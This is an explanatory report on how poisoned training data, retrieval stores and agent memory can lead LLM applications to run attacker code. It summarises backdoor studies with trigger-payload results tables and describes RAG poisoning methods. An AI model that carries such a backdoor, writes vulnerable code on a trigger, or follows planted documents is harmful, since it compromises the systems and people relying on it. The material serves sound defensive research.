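# How poisoned data can lead an LLM application to run an attacker's code

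## The attack chain and the parts of an application it passes through

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself it can only produce text, but most products surround it with other software. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to such products, defines an LLM system as a set of software components that put a model to use, including a user interface, databases and modules that process the model's input and output. These components can cause a computer to run a command that the model has written.

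Data poisoning means planting data in a training set, or in a store the model reads from, to change what the model outputs. Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. Poisoning can lead to RCE if the application acts on the model's output without an independent check that can stop harmful output. The attacker needs no password for the machine and may never use the application.

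### One request, harmless and then poisoned

Suppose a company gives its engineers an operations assistant built from common parts. An engineer tells it that a server's disk is nearly full and asks for help. The application searches the company's maintenance pages, finds the one on clearing old log files, and adds it to the model's input along with the engineer's request and the developer's standing instructions. The model writes a command that deletes logs more than a month old. The application's backend, which runs on the company's servers out of the engineer's sight, passes the command to a shell, a program that executes text commands. The shell deletes the old logs, which frees space on the disk.

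Nothing checked the command along the way. On this occasion nothing needed to, because the page was right and the model followed it.

Now an attacker with edit rights changes the page. It still looks like routine maintenance, but the procedure includes an extra step that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. A week later, another engineer asks the same ordinary question. The search returns the altered page, and the model follows it as it did the original. The backend passes the model's output to the shell, which runs the attacker's script even though the attacker never touched the backend.

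The same attack can happen without any change to the maintenance pages. In this version, the attacker published documents on the public web long before the company bought its assistant, and a model developer collected them as training data. From these documents, the model learned to write the attacker's command whenever a certain feature, the trigger, appears in its input. This learned behaviour is called a backdoor. The trigger might be something as ordinary as part of a file path, which an engineer eventually includes in a request. At the backend, this looks the same as the case of the altered page, because in both cases a command arrives from the model and the shell runs it.

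### Where the model's text comes from

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large corpus, much of it from the public web. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. They may train it further on pairs of answers in which the better one is marked, or on tasks whose results a program can check.

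In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models through all of these stages to produce command-line assistants. They point out that anyone who posts on the web may get text into the pretraining corpus, whereas developers usually curate the data for later stages privately. But a developer who buys fine-tuning examples from a supplier, or takes them from a public collection, gives more people a chance to tamper with them.

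The model learns during training, but the application also gives it text with each request. The operations assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Typically, a program collects the pages in advance and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. It stores these embeddings in a vector database. When a request arrives, the application converts it into an embedding too, finds the passages whose embeddings are closest, and adds those passages to the input. Because this process doesn't change the model, an attacker who poisons the database doesn't have to wait for a training run.

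Outsiders can sometimes write to such a store without an account on the company's systems. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* describes a RAG application that collected comments from a developer forum alongside internal documents. The application stored an attacker's forum post in the same database as the confidential material and retrieved it when a different user asked about a related topic. It would keep retrieving the post for such questions until the post was removed from the database.

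Nothing in a model's input enforces a difference between instructions and reference material. A database can tell a command from a value if the programmer passes the two separately. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a security vendor's guide, points out that a model has no equivalent, because standing instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results all arrive in one stream. Prompt injection exploits this with input text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

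A poisoned document does not have to contain a prompt injection, though. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Its entry on the poisoning of retrieval stores, *RAG Poisoning*, covers planted content that is false or misleading as well as content that includes malicious instructions. The altered maintenance page is of the first kind, since it contained a bad procedure but no instructions to the model.

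Poisoned data can also reach assistants that use other services or keep notes in two more ways. The first is described in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers content that an attacker places on a victim's system where one of the assistant's tools will retrieve it. The second is through text that some assistants save from one session for use in later ones. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that acts across a user's systems without continuous supervision. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, user commands and the output of third-party add-ons identically, with no levels of trust and no expiry date, so the author of a web page could in effect write to the assistant's memory.

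| What the model learns from or reads | Who can write to it | In the operations assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Anyone whose pages the developer's crawler collects | Public manuals and forum answers |
| Fine-tuning and later training data | The developer's staff, data suppliers, contributors to public collections | Past requests with approved commands |
| Retrieval store | Anyone with edit rights to an indexed page, and the public if the index takes in open forums | Maintenance pages |
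| Saved memory | Users, plus the authors of any page or add-on whose text the assistant saves | Notes from earlier incidents |
| Data behind a tool | Anyone who can put a message or file where the tool looks | Support tickets, log files |
| The request | The user | The engineer's question |

### From text to a running command

A model acts on the world through tool calls. It writes the name of a tool and the values to give it in a format that the surrounding program recognises, and the program carries out the operation. An LLM with such tools is an agent. The operations assistant is a very small agent with one powerful tool, the shell.

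The shell call is also a sink, meaning an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. Database queries and functions that evaluate text as program code are sinks too. Programmers have guarded sinks against text from web forms for decades. Here the attacker's text first passes through a model, which may rephrase it, and by the time it reaches the sink it looks as if the application produced it.

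How much an attacker gains from RCE depends on where the code runs. The damage is small if the backend's account can only read and delete log files, but the attacker may control the whole machine if the account has administrator rights. The attacker can also change what the attack does after the model has been poisoned. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the payload (the output the attacker wants from the model) is a command that fetches a script from a fixed address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without altering the model again.

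### The four links

The route from planted data to running code has four links.

1. Poisoned data enters a training set or a store that the model reads from.
2. The model gives the attacker's output, because of what it learned or what it has just read.
3. The application trusts that output, in the sense that it acts on it with no independent check able to stop a harmful one.
4. The code runs, on a machine and with permissions that make it useful to the attacker.

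The attack fails if any one of the four conditions is not met. In the operations assistant, a reviewer might reject the edit to the maintenance page. The search might never return the page, or the model might leave out the unusual extra step. The backend might accept only commands from a short list, or the shell might have no network access, so the script can't be downloaded.

A study can cover the whole attack chain and still measure only part of it. Hu and colleagues mixed poison into 0.1% of a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens (fragments of text), then trained the model further on clean data. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts that contained an ordinary file path as the trigger. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string planted in material such as a support ticket. The payload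 essentially never appeared on ordinary prompts without a trigger.

These results measure the second link. The researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves and assumed an agent whose output is sent to a terminal as commands. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained the payload, and a separate model judged that nearly all of those payloads would have downloaded and run the script. The results are strong evidence that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive into a working agent. They don't show how easily an outsider could get that much text into a real developer's corpus, or how often real applications would run the command without checking it.

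### How existing classifications divide the chain

Security specialists know the parts of this attack chain but mostly classify them as separate risks. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on application security, lists the ten most serious risks to LLM applications. The 2025 list has one entry for the start of the chain and another for the end.

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* describes the manipulation of pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. In one scenario, an attacker uses poisoning to insert a trigger, which could leave the victim open to "hidden command execution". The entry does not explain how a command gets from the model to something that will run it.

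OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers that part, where applications pass model output to other components without enough validation. Its first example is output that goes straight into a shell or a function that evaluates code, resulting in remote code execution. It advises developers to treat the model as any other user and validate its output, because someone can control that output through the prompt. None of its six scenarios lists poisoned training data as the cause. The operations assistant is open only to trusted staff and is still unsafe, but a developer who read only this entry might conclude that such an assistant was safe.

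OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list on August 3, 2026, which still treats poisoning and improper output handling as separate entries. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another vendor's account, lists poisoning as LLM05:2026 and improper output handling as LLM10:2026. The label "LLM05" is therefore ambiguous without a year, because it meant improper output handling in the 2025 list.

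The scope of the entries has also changed. According to Respan's summary, poisoning now extends to anywhere an application ingests, retrieves or reuses data, which clearly includes the altered maintenance page. Another entry, excessive agency, now ranks third. It covers damaging actions that follow from manipulated model output, whatever caused the manipulation, so it applies to the later links in the chain regardless of how the first one occurred.

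According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, and gave this data a quarter of the weight in its new ranking and a vote of practitioners the rest. Output handling fell from fifth place to tenth. Invicti attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent, and notes that the entry was expanded to cover terminals. The ranking treats poisoning and careless output handling as separate categories, so it can't show how often they occur together.

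OWASP's companion list for agents, released in December 2025, also separates poisoning from code execution. It lists Unexpected Code Execution as ASI05 and Memory and Context Poisoning as ASI06 (OWASP, 2025). Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* comes closest to connecting the two. Its description of ASI05 says that crafted prompts or poisoned inputs trigger unsafe code generation or shell execution, though this concerns what an agent reads, not what a model learned in training.

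MITRE connects the steps from planted text to running code more in its case studies than in its individual definitions. In one OpenClaw case, a proof of concept, researchers hid a malicious prompt in an add-on and got code to run on the user's system. In another, instructions on a web page led the model to call an unrestricted execution tool, and a script then planted further instructions for later sessions. None of the four OpenClaw cases starts from poisoned training data.

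NVIDIA's framework comes closest to covering the whole sequence. It divides an attack into reconnaissance, poisoning, hijacking of the model's output, persistence and impact, and it includes training-data poisoning as one way to begin. According to the framework, a model often cannot cause harm itself, but its outputs do when an application connects them to tools. However, the framework treats the application's trust in the model's output as part of the impact stage, and its worked example ends with stolen data rather than an attacker's code running on a server. Treating trust as a separate link is useful because it is the part that the application's developer controls most directly.

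### Attacks that resemble the chain

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application. The model's output may reach the same shell through the same missing check, but nobody has planted any data, and NVIDIA notes that the effect typically stays within the attacker's own session. A poisoned page, by contrast, affects other people's requests. If the page contains instructions to the model, it is both an indirect prompt injection and a case of data poisoning.

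Some model file formats can carry executable code along with the model's learned numbers, and that code runs when a program loads the file. OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry mentions this as a risk beyond data poisoning. Inspecting the model's output can't stop the code, because it runs before the model produces any.

Ordinary malware in a software package also runs without a model, when someone installs the package or a program uses it. But if poisoned data leads a model to recommend the package and an application installs it because of that recommendation, all four links of the attack chain are present, and the package is the payload delivered by the last link. Some reported incidents are harder to classify, particularly when a malicious add-on contains both a prompt and its own code.

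## Poisoned training data and the backdoors it leaves

### How training ties a trigger to a payload

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more likely. If enough documents contain the attacker's trigger followed by the payload, these adjustments raise the probability of the payload whenever the trigger appears.

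Behaviour without the trigger stays normal because poison makes up so little of the corpus. If ε is the poison's share of the tokens, training reduces the quantity

(1 − ε) × error on clean text + ε × error on poison

where error means how badly the model predicts the next token. With ε at 0.1%, clean text carries 99.9% of the weight. A model that wrote the payload everywhere would predict clean text badly, so training steers it away from doing that. Writing the payload only after the trigger lowers the error on poison and costs almost nothing on clean text, which hardly ever contains the trigger.

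This also suggests why a backdoor can outlast later training. Fine-tuning on clean examples corrects the model's answers to those examples, but none of them pairs the trigger with a harmless answer, so nothing in the clean data directly contradicts the association. Fine-tuning could still weaken the association by accident, since it changes the same parameters, but only experiments can show by how much.

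An attacker who runs the fine-tuning can deliberately train the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, did this with code-completion models. They express the attacker's aim as the probability that the model writes vulnerable code when the trigger is present plus the probability that it doesn't when the trigger is absent. They paired each vulnerable example that had the trigger with a secure version that lacked it, so the model was trained on both behaviours.

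### A backdoor that lasted through an agent's whole training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write exploitable code when the prompt gave a certain year, and later safety training failed to remove this backdoor. But fine-tuning a model directly takes access that an outsider rarely has.

Hu and colleagues tested whether poison in the pretraining corpus alone was enough. They used the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family, at three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). They mixed 0.1% poison into FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and ran every poisoned configuration with three random seeds.

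Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, drafted two types of poisoned data. Demonstrations are transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant answers with the payload. Declarations are ordinary-looking documents, such as changelogs, forum answers and manual pages, that present the link between trigger and payload as a fact. One declaration is a routine note about a code change, with a line stating that a setup step at a certain path now runs the command.

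Hu and colleagues tried each design with a rare trigger and an ordinary one. The rare trigger is a string of characters that doesn't appear in normal text, so the attacker has to plant it where the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger is any file path that includes a particular company's name, so that company's engineers would supply it during their normal work.

The later training used only clean data. It began with fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half terminal work and half general requests, plus about 15,000 safety examples. It continued with preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety and ended with reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks whose results a program could check.

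The researchers tested the finished agents on about 1,000 new requests for each trigger and drew 32 answers to each request. Pass@32 is the share of requests for which at least one answer contained the payload, and Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contained it. The figures below are averages over the three seeds after the last stage of training.

| Poison design and trigger | Measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
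|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, ordinary path | Pass@32 | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Declarations, ordinary path | Pass@1 | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Declarations, rare string | Pass@32 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Declarations, rare string | Pass@1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Demonstrations, ordinary path | Pass@32 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Demonstrations, ordinary path | Pass@1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
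| Demonstrations, rare string | Pass@32 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Demonstrations, rare string | Pass@1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pass@1 measures the risk to an application that runs the first command it receives, and is about one in two for the 4B model in the worst case. Hu and colleagues chose Pass@32 because it suits an attacker who can wait while many users send many requests.

The two measures also show that the backdoor fires unevenly across requests. With the rare trigger, the 4B model's Pass@1 is 1.8%. If every request had that same chance, 32 independent tries would succeed on 1 − 0.982³² of requests, or about 44%. The measured figure for 32 tries is 10.5%, so the payload must have appeared repeatedly on a small group of requests and never on the others.

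Results varied a lot between seeds, and a real attacker can't control how a developer's training run turns out. For the 1.7B model with declarations and the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The 4B model was steadier, at 87.9% to 96.7%, but with the rare trigger it ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Most of the effect appeared at fine-tuning. After pretraining, the 4B model averaged 30.2% with the ordinary trigger, and its three seeds ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low figures at this stage to the chat format of the test requests, which a freshly pretrained model hasn't learned. The average was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, reinforcement learning lowered the average from 13.8% to 10.5%.

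### What the controls establish

The poison clearly caused the models to write the payload, since models that Hu and colleagues trained without it never did, even when the request contained a trigger. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models wrote the payload in 0.0% of their answers to 300 ordinary terminal requests. When the researchers removed the trigger from the rare-trigger requests or replaced it with a neutral identifier, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

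It is less clear how much of the 92.7% comes from the file path. The requests with the ordinary trigger were setup requests, and an example in the paper asks for a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is a natural answer to that. For the rare trigger, the researchers excluded downloads and installations, and used jobs such as checking files and logs instead. They report no control in which a setup request contained a path without the company's name, so the models might have written the payload for some setup requests whatever the path was. The contrast between 92.7% and 10.5% reflects different tasks as well as different triggers.

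After fine-tuning, the 4B model's pass@32 was 92.0% on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data and 92.2% on paths taken from it, so the backdoor doesn't depend on memorised paths. But both sets of requests had the company's name in the path and involved a setup job, so this comparison can't separate the effects of those two features.

Tests of ability did not reveal a backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. At the end of training, they got the first token of the command right on 67.2% of terminal tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

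The study counted an attack as successful if the model produced the command in a single reply of up to 256 tokens, and did not require damage to a live system. A judge model rated a sample of the commands and found that 98.5% of those with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those with the rare one were likely to work if pasted into a shell.

### Why a stated rule may outlast an example

Hu and colleagues suggest that the two poison designs teach a model different things. Demonstrations teach it to respond to the trigger in a certain way, which clean fine-tuning can easily overwrite because it contains many similar exchanges with harmless responses. A declaration teaches something more like a fact about how certain systems work. Harmless exchanges teach the model to use a terminal but don't correct that fact, so the finished agent can still act on it. The idea draws on Wang and colleagues (2025),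 who found that training a model on documents that merely state a claim can lead it to act as though the claim were true.

The researchers suggest this explanation but didn't test it, and their figures for demonstrations don't fit it neatly. If fine-tuning had overwritten the pattern, the pattern would be expected to appear before fine-tuning, yet Pass@32 for demonstrations was at most 0.9% in any run straight after pretraining. The unfamiliar chat format may have hidden the pattern. The demonstrations used 32 public chat formats and avoided the one the finished agent would use, because an outside attacker wouldn't know it. Testing the pretrained models in those 32 formats would show whether they had learned the demonstrations.

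The declarations also came in more styles than the demonstrations, 50 compared with 20, though both designs drew on 10,000 topics. More variety might help an association survive whether or not it amounts to a belief, so a fair comparison would give both designs the same topics, styles and lengths.

A more direct test would add clean documents that contradict the planted rule. If the explanation is right, a modest number of these documents should weaken the backdoor more than the same number of harmless terminal sessions. Researchers could also ask the models what to do when they see such a path, and check whether the models that can state the rule are the ones that act on it.

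Someone cleaning training data might look for poison by searching for chat transcripts that end in suspicious commands. In this experiment, that search would have caught only the design that barely worked.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Tangermann reports in *Researchers Find It's Shockingly Easy to Cause AI to Lose Its Mind* that Souly and colleagues (2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, needed as few as 250 documents to plant a backdoor, and that the attack worked about equally well in models of four sizes. Many people had been reassured by the idea that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which means more documents for a larger model because developers train it on more text. If the number of documents matters and not their share, poisoning gets easier as corpora grow, since an attacker has more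 places to put the same 250 documents.

The payload in that study was gibberish, though, so almost any nonsense after the trigger phrase would serve the attacker's purpose. A command has to contain exactly the right address, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment it also had to survive three stages of later training. Their five runs with 250 documents covered all three model sizes, and Pass@32 was 0.0% in every run. For now, 250 is not a sound estimate of how many documents remote code execution requires.

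Their main attack used far more. Topics multiplied by styles gives 500,000 declarations, which matches 0.1% of the corpus at about 200 tokens each. They also tried smaller amounts, with a single seed each time because of the computing cost. These are the results with the rare trigger after the last stage of training:

| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Poison documents | Share of corpus | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
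| 4B | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

When poison made up 0.0005% of the training tokens, or one in 200,000, the 4B model wrote the payload at least once for about 1.4% of requests with the trigger, and never for the same tasks without it. On a single attempt, it wrote the payload 0.07% of the time (pass@1). The backdoor survived, but very weakly. The run with twenty times as many documents scored lower. Hu and colleagues attribute that to noise, which is plausible, but then the 1.4% is noisy too.

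The 1.7B model's result is even stranger. Its attack success rate was 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents, while models of that size averaged 4.0% in the main experiment with ten times as many. This run used a smaller corpus, and results vary widely between seeds, which may explain the difference. These runs show that a small number of poisoned documents can leave a backdoor, but there are too few of them to show how attack success depends on that number.

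### Whether planted text reaches a real corpus

Publishing a document doesn't put it in anyone's training data. A crawler has to collect the page, a program has to extract the text, and the page has to get past several filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for text that an attacker posts as public comments on other people's websites. They multiply three probabilities:

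P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training corpora draw on, and found a comment system on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in their own copies of these pages with planted questions and answers, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained after extraction.

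The filtering step used the pipeline behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Language filters, which keep English text, passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% of the original pages. Multiplying this survival rate by the two earlier probabilities gives about 0.13%. Pages with their original comments survived filtering at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the planted text did little to make the filters reject a page.

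At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into a corpus takes attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting. At the same rate, the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main attack would take attempts on about 385 million pages. That count includes pages with no comment system, where every attempt fails. An attacker who tried only pages that take comments would have a success rate of about 4%, but would still have to post on some 13 million pages.

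The two studies are only roughly comparable, because Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged 37.5 words and shared a page with somebody else's writing, whereas Hu and colleagues' poison consisted of complete documents. Still, they suggest that an outsider could place enough text through comments for the gibberish attack, but would struggle to place enough for the command attack in its strongest form.

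Attackers can also poison training data without posting comments. Graf and colleagues describe earlier work by Carlini and colleagues (2024), who showed that an attacker can take control of whole pages by buying expired web addresses that a published dataset still points to, or can edit Wikipedia. Advertising didn't work, because the crawler doesn't save the text of advertisements.

Anonymous posting worked under the default settings in an isolated copy of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments, but nobody posted poison on live websites for this research. Real sites may have protection against automated posting that doesn't show in a saved page, so the estimate could be too high. Large AI companies may also crawl and filter differently.

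Graf and colleagues also tested having a model rewrite web text before another model trains on it. Rewriting removed poison that looked unnatural, such as triggers for gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted claims about the world kept their meaning. Declarations about what a file path calls for resemble such claims, but the attack also requires the address in the payload to survive unchanged, which neither study tested.

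### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

In their main results, Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own. Graf and colleagues found that larger models were less vulnerable to a different kind of poison. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

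With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning brought these rates to 54.0% and 51.3%, nearly erasing the difference. The smallest model kept more of the effect, as fine-tuning only reduced its gap over a clean model from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that a general preference between companies has no rare trigger to separate it from the model's other behavior, so changes to the model's ordinary answers can erase it. The form of the poison may matter too. Graf and colleagues wrote theirs as questions with answers, which is closer to Hu and colleagues' demonstrations than to their declarations. The model sizes also barely overlap, since Graf and colleagues' largest model is only about twice as big as the smallest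 that Hu and colleagues trained.

These studies don't show what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger. Souly and colleagues found that model size had hardly any effect, Hu and colleagues found a strong effect, and Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning reversed the effect of size. Hu and colleagues also note that production training now often includes an intermediate stage on high-quality data, which their experiment lacked. We don't know how that stage would affect a backdoor.

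### Attacks through fine-tuning

An attacker who can tamper with the fine-tuning data, or who does the fine-tuning, may need far fewer examples. Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the code-security company Semgrep, tested this on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a remote code execution flaw. The job took about an hour and cost less than $100.

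Before trying a backdoor, she tested a harmless change. In a social-media post quoted by the French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, she describes fine-tuning a model to switch from one JavaScript naming convention to another. The model used the new convention even when she explicitly told it to keep the original.

Paxton-Fear used ten examples and Hu and colleagues used half a million documents, but the two experiments set very different tasks. Paxton-Fear changed a finished model, so no later training could weaken her poison, whereas Hu and colleagues' poison had to survive everything a developer did afterwards. Both press accounts of her experiment describe consistently vulnerable code and mention no trigger. If there was none, the model would have written vulnerable code in general, and anyone who checked a sample would have had a good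 chance of noticing.

Digital Trends calls the result reliable but gives no success rate, model name or number of test prompts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often the attack works, though it is good evidence that the attack needs few resources. The missing details also make it hard to weigh her observation that larger models were easier to poison.

Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes a backdoor that depends on context. He fine-tuned it into five open-weight models with different architectures, using an adapter, a small set of added parameters that leaves the original ones unchanged. The altered models inserted malicious code into particular codebases and otherwise behaved normally. Someone who downloads such a model can't find the change by reading its parameters, as Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the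 AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains.

Backdoors from fine-tuning can also survive further training. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* covers fine-tuning split across several computers, where the attack still succeeded in 60% of cases after safety training on the final model.

### A harmful command and vulnerable code

Hu and colleagues' payload is a command that does harm as soon as an application passes it to a shell, on whatever machine the agent is using. Paxton-Fear's model wrote vulnerable code, which does no harm by itself. Someone has to accept the code and put it into a working product, and then the attacker has to find the product and send input that exploits the flaw. The attacker's code may run on a company's public server months after the model wrote the faulty function on a developer's laptop.

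Vulnerable code changes who has to trust the model. Instead of an application that runs a command, it is usually a developer who accepts a suggestion, and later everyone who reviews or deploys the program. Vulnerable code is also harder to recognize as an attack, because a missing check on user input looks like an ordinary programming mistake, while a command that downloads and runs an unknown script looks suspicious to anyone who reads it.

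Tran and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on vulnerable code. In their scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight code model and publishes it as a secure one. The trigger is the formatting of the developer's own code, such as its spacing and line breaks, which many programmers leave to an automatic tool. Of the 100 leading Python projects the researchers reviewed, excluding those that had no code or took no contributions, 68% enforced a code style. The attacker can therefore count on some developers supplying the trigger in every request, and can look up a target's habits in public code.

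The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter code model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on real scripts in five popular styles to teach it to tell the styles apart. They then fine-tuned it on the paired vulnerable and secure examples, making a separate poisoned model for each of five common weaknesses. The test scripts were real code chosen to suit each weakness. The table shows the share of completions that CodeQL, a program that looks for flaws in source code, marked as vulnerable.

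| Weakness | Poisoned model, trigger style | Poisoned model, no trigger | Original model, trigger style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor checking of input | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Operating-system command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

Command injection is the weakness closest to remote code execution, because it lets an attacker insert their own commands into one that the program runs. The poisoned model produced this flaw in about four out of five completions of scripts suited to it. The rate was 30.8% on randomly chosen scripts, many of which offered little opportunity for the flaw. A model with a fixed trigger phrase, trained as in *Sleeper Agents*, produced it in 46.3% of completions of the suitable scripts.

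CodeQL also helped select the vulnerable training examples, so the model could have learned to write the patterns that CodeQL flags. Nobody tried to exploit the completions, and a flagged function may be harmless in practice. These percentages therefore measure flawed code rather than successful break-ins.

The poisoning did reduce the model's coding ability somewhat. On HumanEval, a standard test of short programming problems, the original model solved 85.4%, and the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. A buyer who carefully compared a poisoned version with the original might notice the difference, but few people have the original at hand when they try a model under a new name.

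Asking for secure code didn't help. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid command injection, the rate of that weakness on a set of generated test scripts went from 93.0% to 93.2%. They also fine-tuned a smaller poisoned model, with 7 billion parameters, on 8,000 secure scripts. Its command injection rate fell from 90.7% to 82.3% with the trigger but rose from 22.3% to 41.6% without it, so the fine-tuning may have made things worse on balance. The rate for SQL injection fell from 72.4% to 60.2%. Tran and colleagues write that attack success stayed above 80% for every weakness under a more elaborate defence based on adversarial training, but their results show 57.8% for SQL injection.

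The attacker controlled all the data these models learned from. No one has tested whether an outsider could get the same result by planting documents on the web. Hu and colleagues showed that poisoned pretraining data can make an agent repeat one fixed command. They find it particularly worrying that a coding agent might write a different, subtle flaw into each project, but leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could produce lasting behavior of this kind.

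## Poisoned documents and memories that a model reads in use

Poisoned documents and memories bypass training, so later fine-tuning can't weaken them. But they have an effect only when the application's search retrieves them, whereas a backdoor is present in the model on every request.

### How a retriever chooses what the model reads

The retriever compares the embedding of the request with that of every stored document and gives each document a score, which Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, write in roughly this form:

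score(Q, T) = similarity(f(Q), g(T))

Here Q is the request, T is a document, and f and g are the encoders, the models that turn them into embeddings. A single encoder may embed both. The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The retriever keeps the k documents with the highest scores. Many applications then use a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the request alongside each candidate and picks the final few for the LLM's input.

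Because k is small, a poisoned document competes for a handful of places with everything else in the store on the same subject. If it wins a place, it still has to change what the model writes. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, who study assistants that retrieve example code, count an attack as successful only if both things happen:

success = 1 if p ∈ E(q) and y contains w, otherwise 0

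The poisoned document is p, E(q) is the set of documents that reach the model for request q, y is the model's output, and w is the flaw the attacker wants in it. Over many requests, this gives

ASR = P(p reaches the model) × P(y contains w, given that p reached the model)

If the application fetches the poisoned document for only half of the relevant requests, the attack can't succeed more than half the time, however persuasive the document is. Making a passage easy to retrieve can also conflict with making it persuasive. A passage that merely repeats the expected question would score well in retrieval but wouldn't advance the attack, and one that contains only the attacker's claim might never reach the model.

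### From several planted passages to one

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024, handled this conflict by dividing each planted passage into two segments. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), explains that one segment raises the passage's score and the other leads the model to the attacker's answer. An attacker with full access to the retriever can tune the scoring segment word by word. Without that access, the attacker can start the passage with the expected question. PoisonedRAG normally planted several passages for each question, which made it more likely that at least one would reach the model.

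Later attacks need only one document and make it look more natural. According to Lu and colleagues, CorruptRAG's document says the true answer is outdated and the false one is current, while AuthChain's supports the false answer with a chain of evidence and signs of authority. Their own attack, ToxicRAG, uses an invented story about why experts abandoned the true answer. Its attack success rate ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 across three sets of questions and four models. It matched or beat the best rival in every case, but the researchers limited every rival to one document per question, and PoisonedRAG normally uses more.

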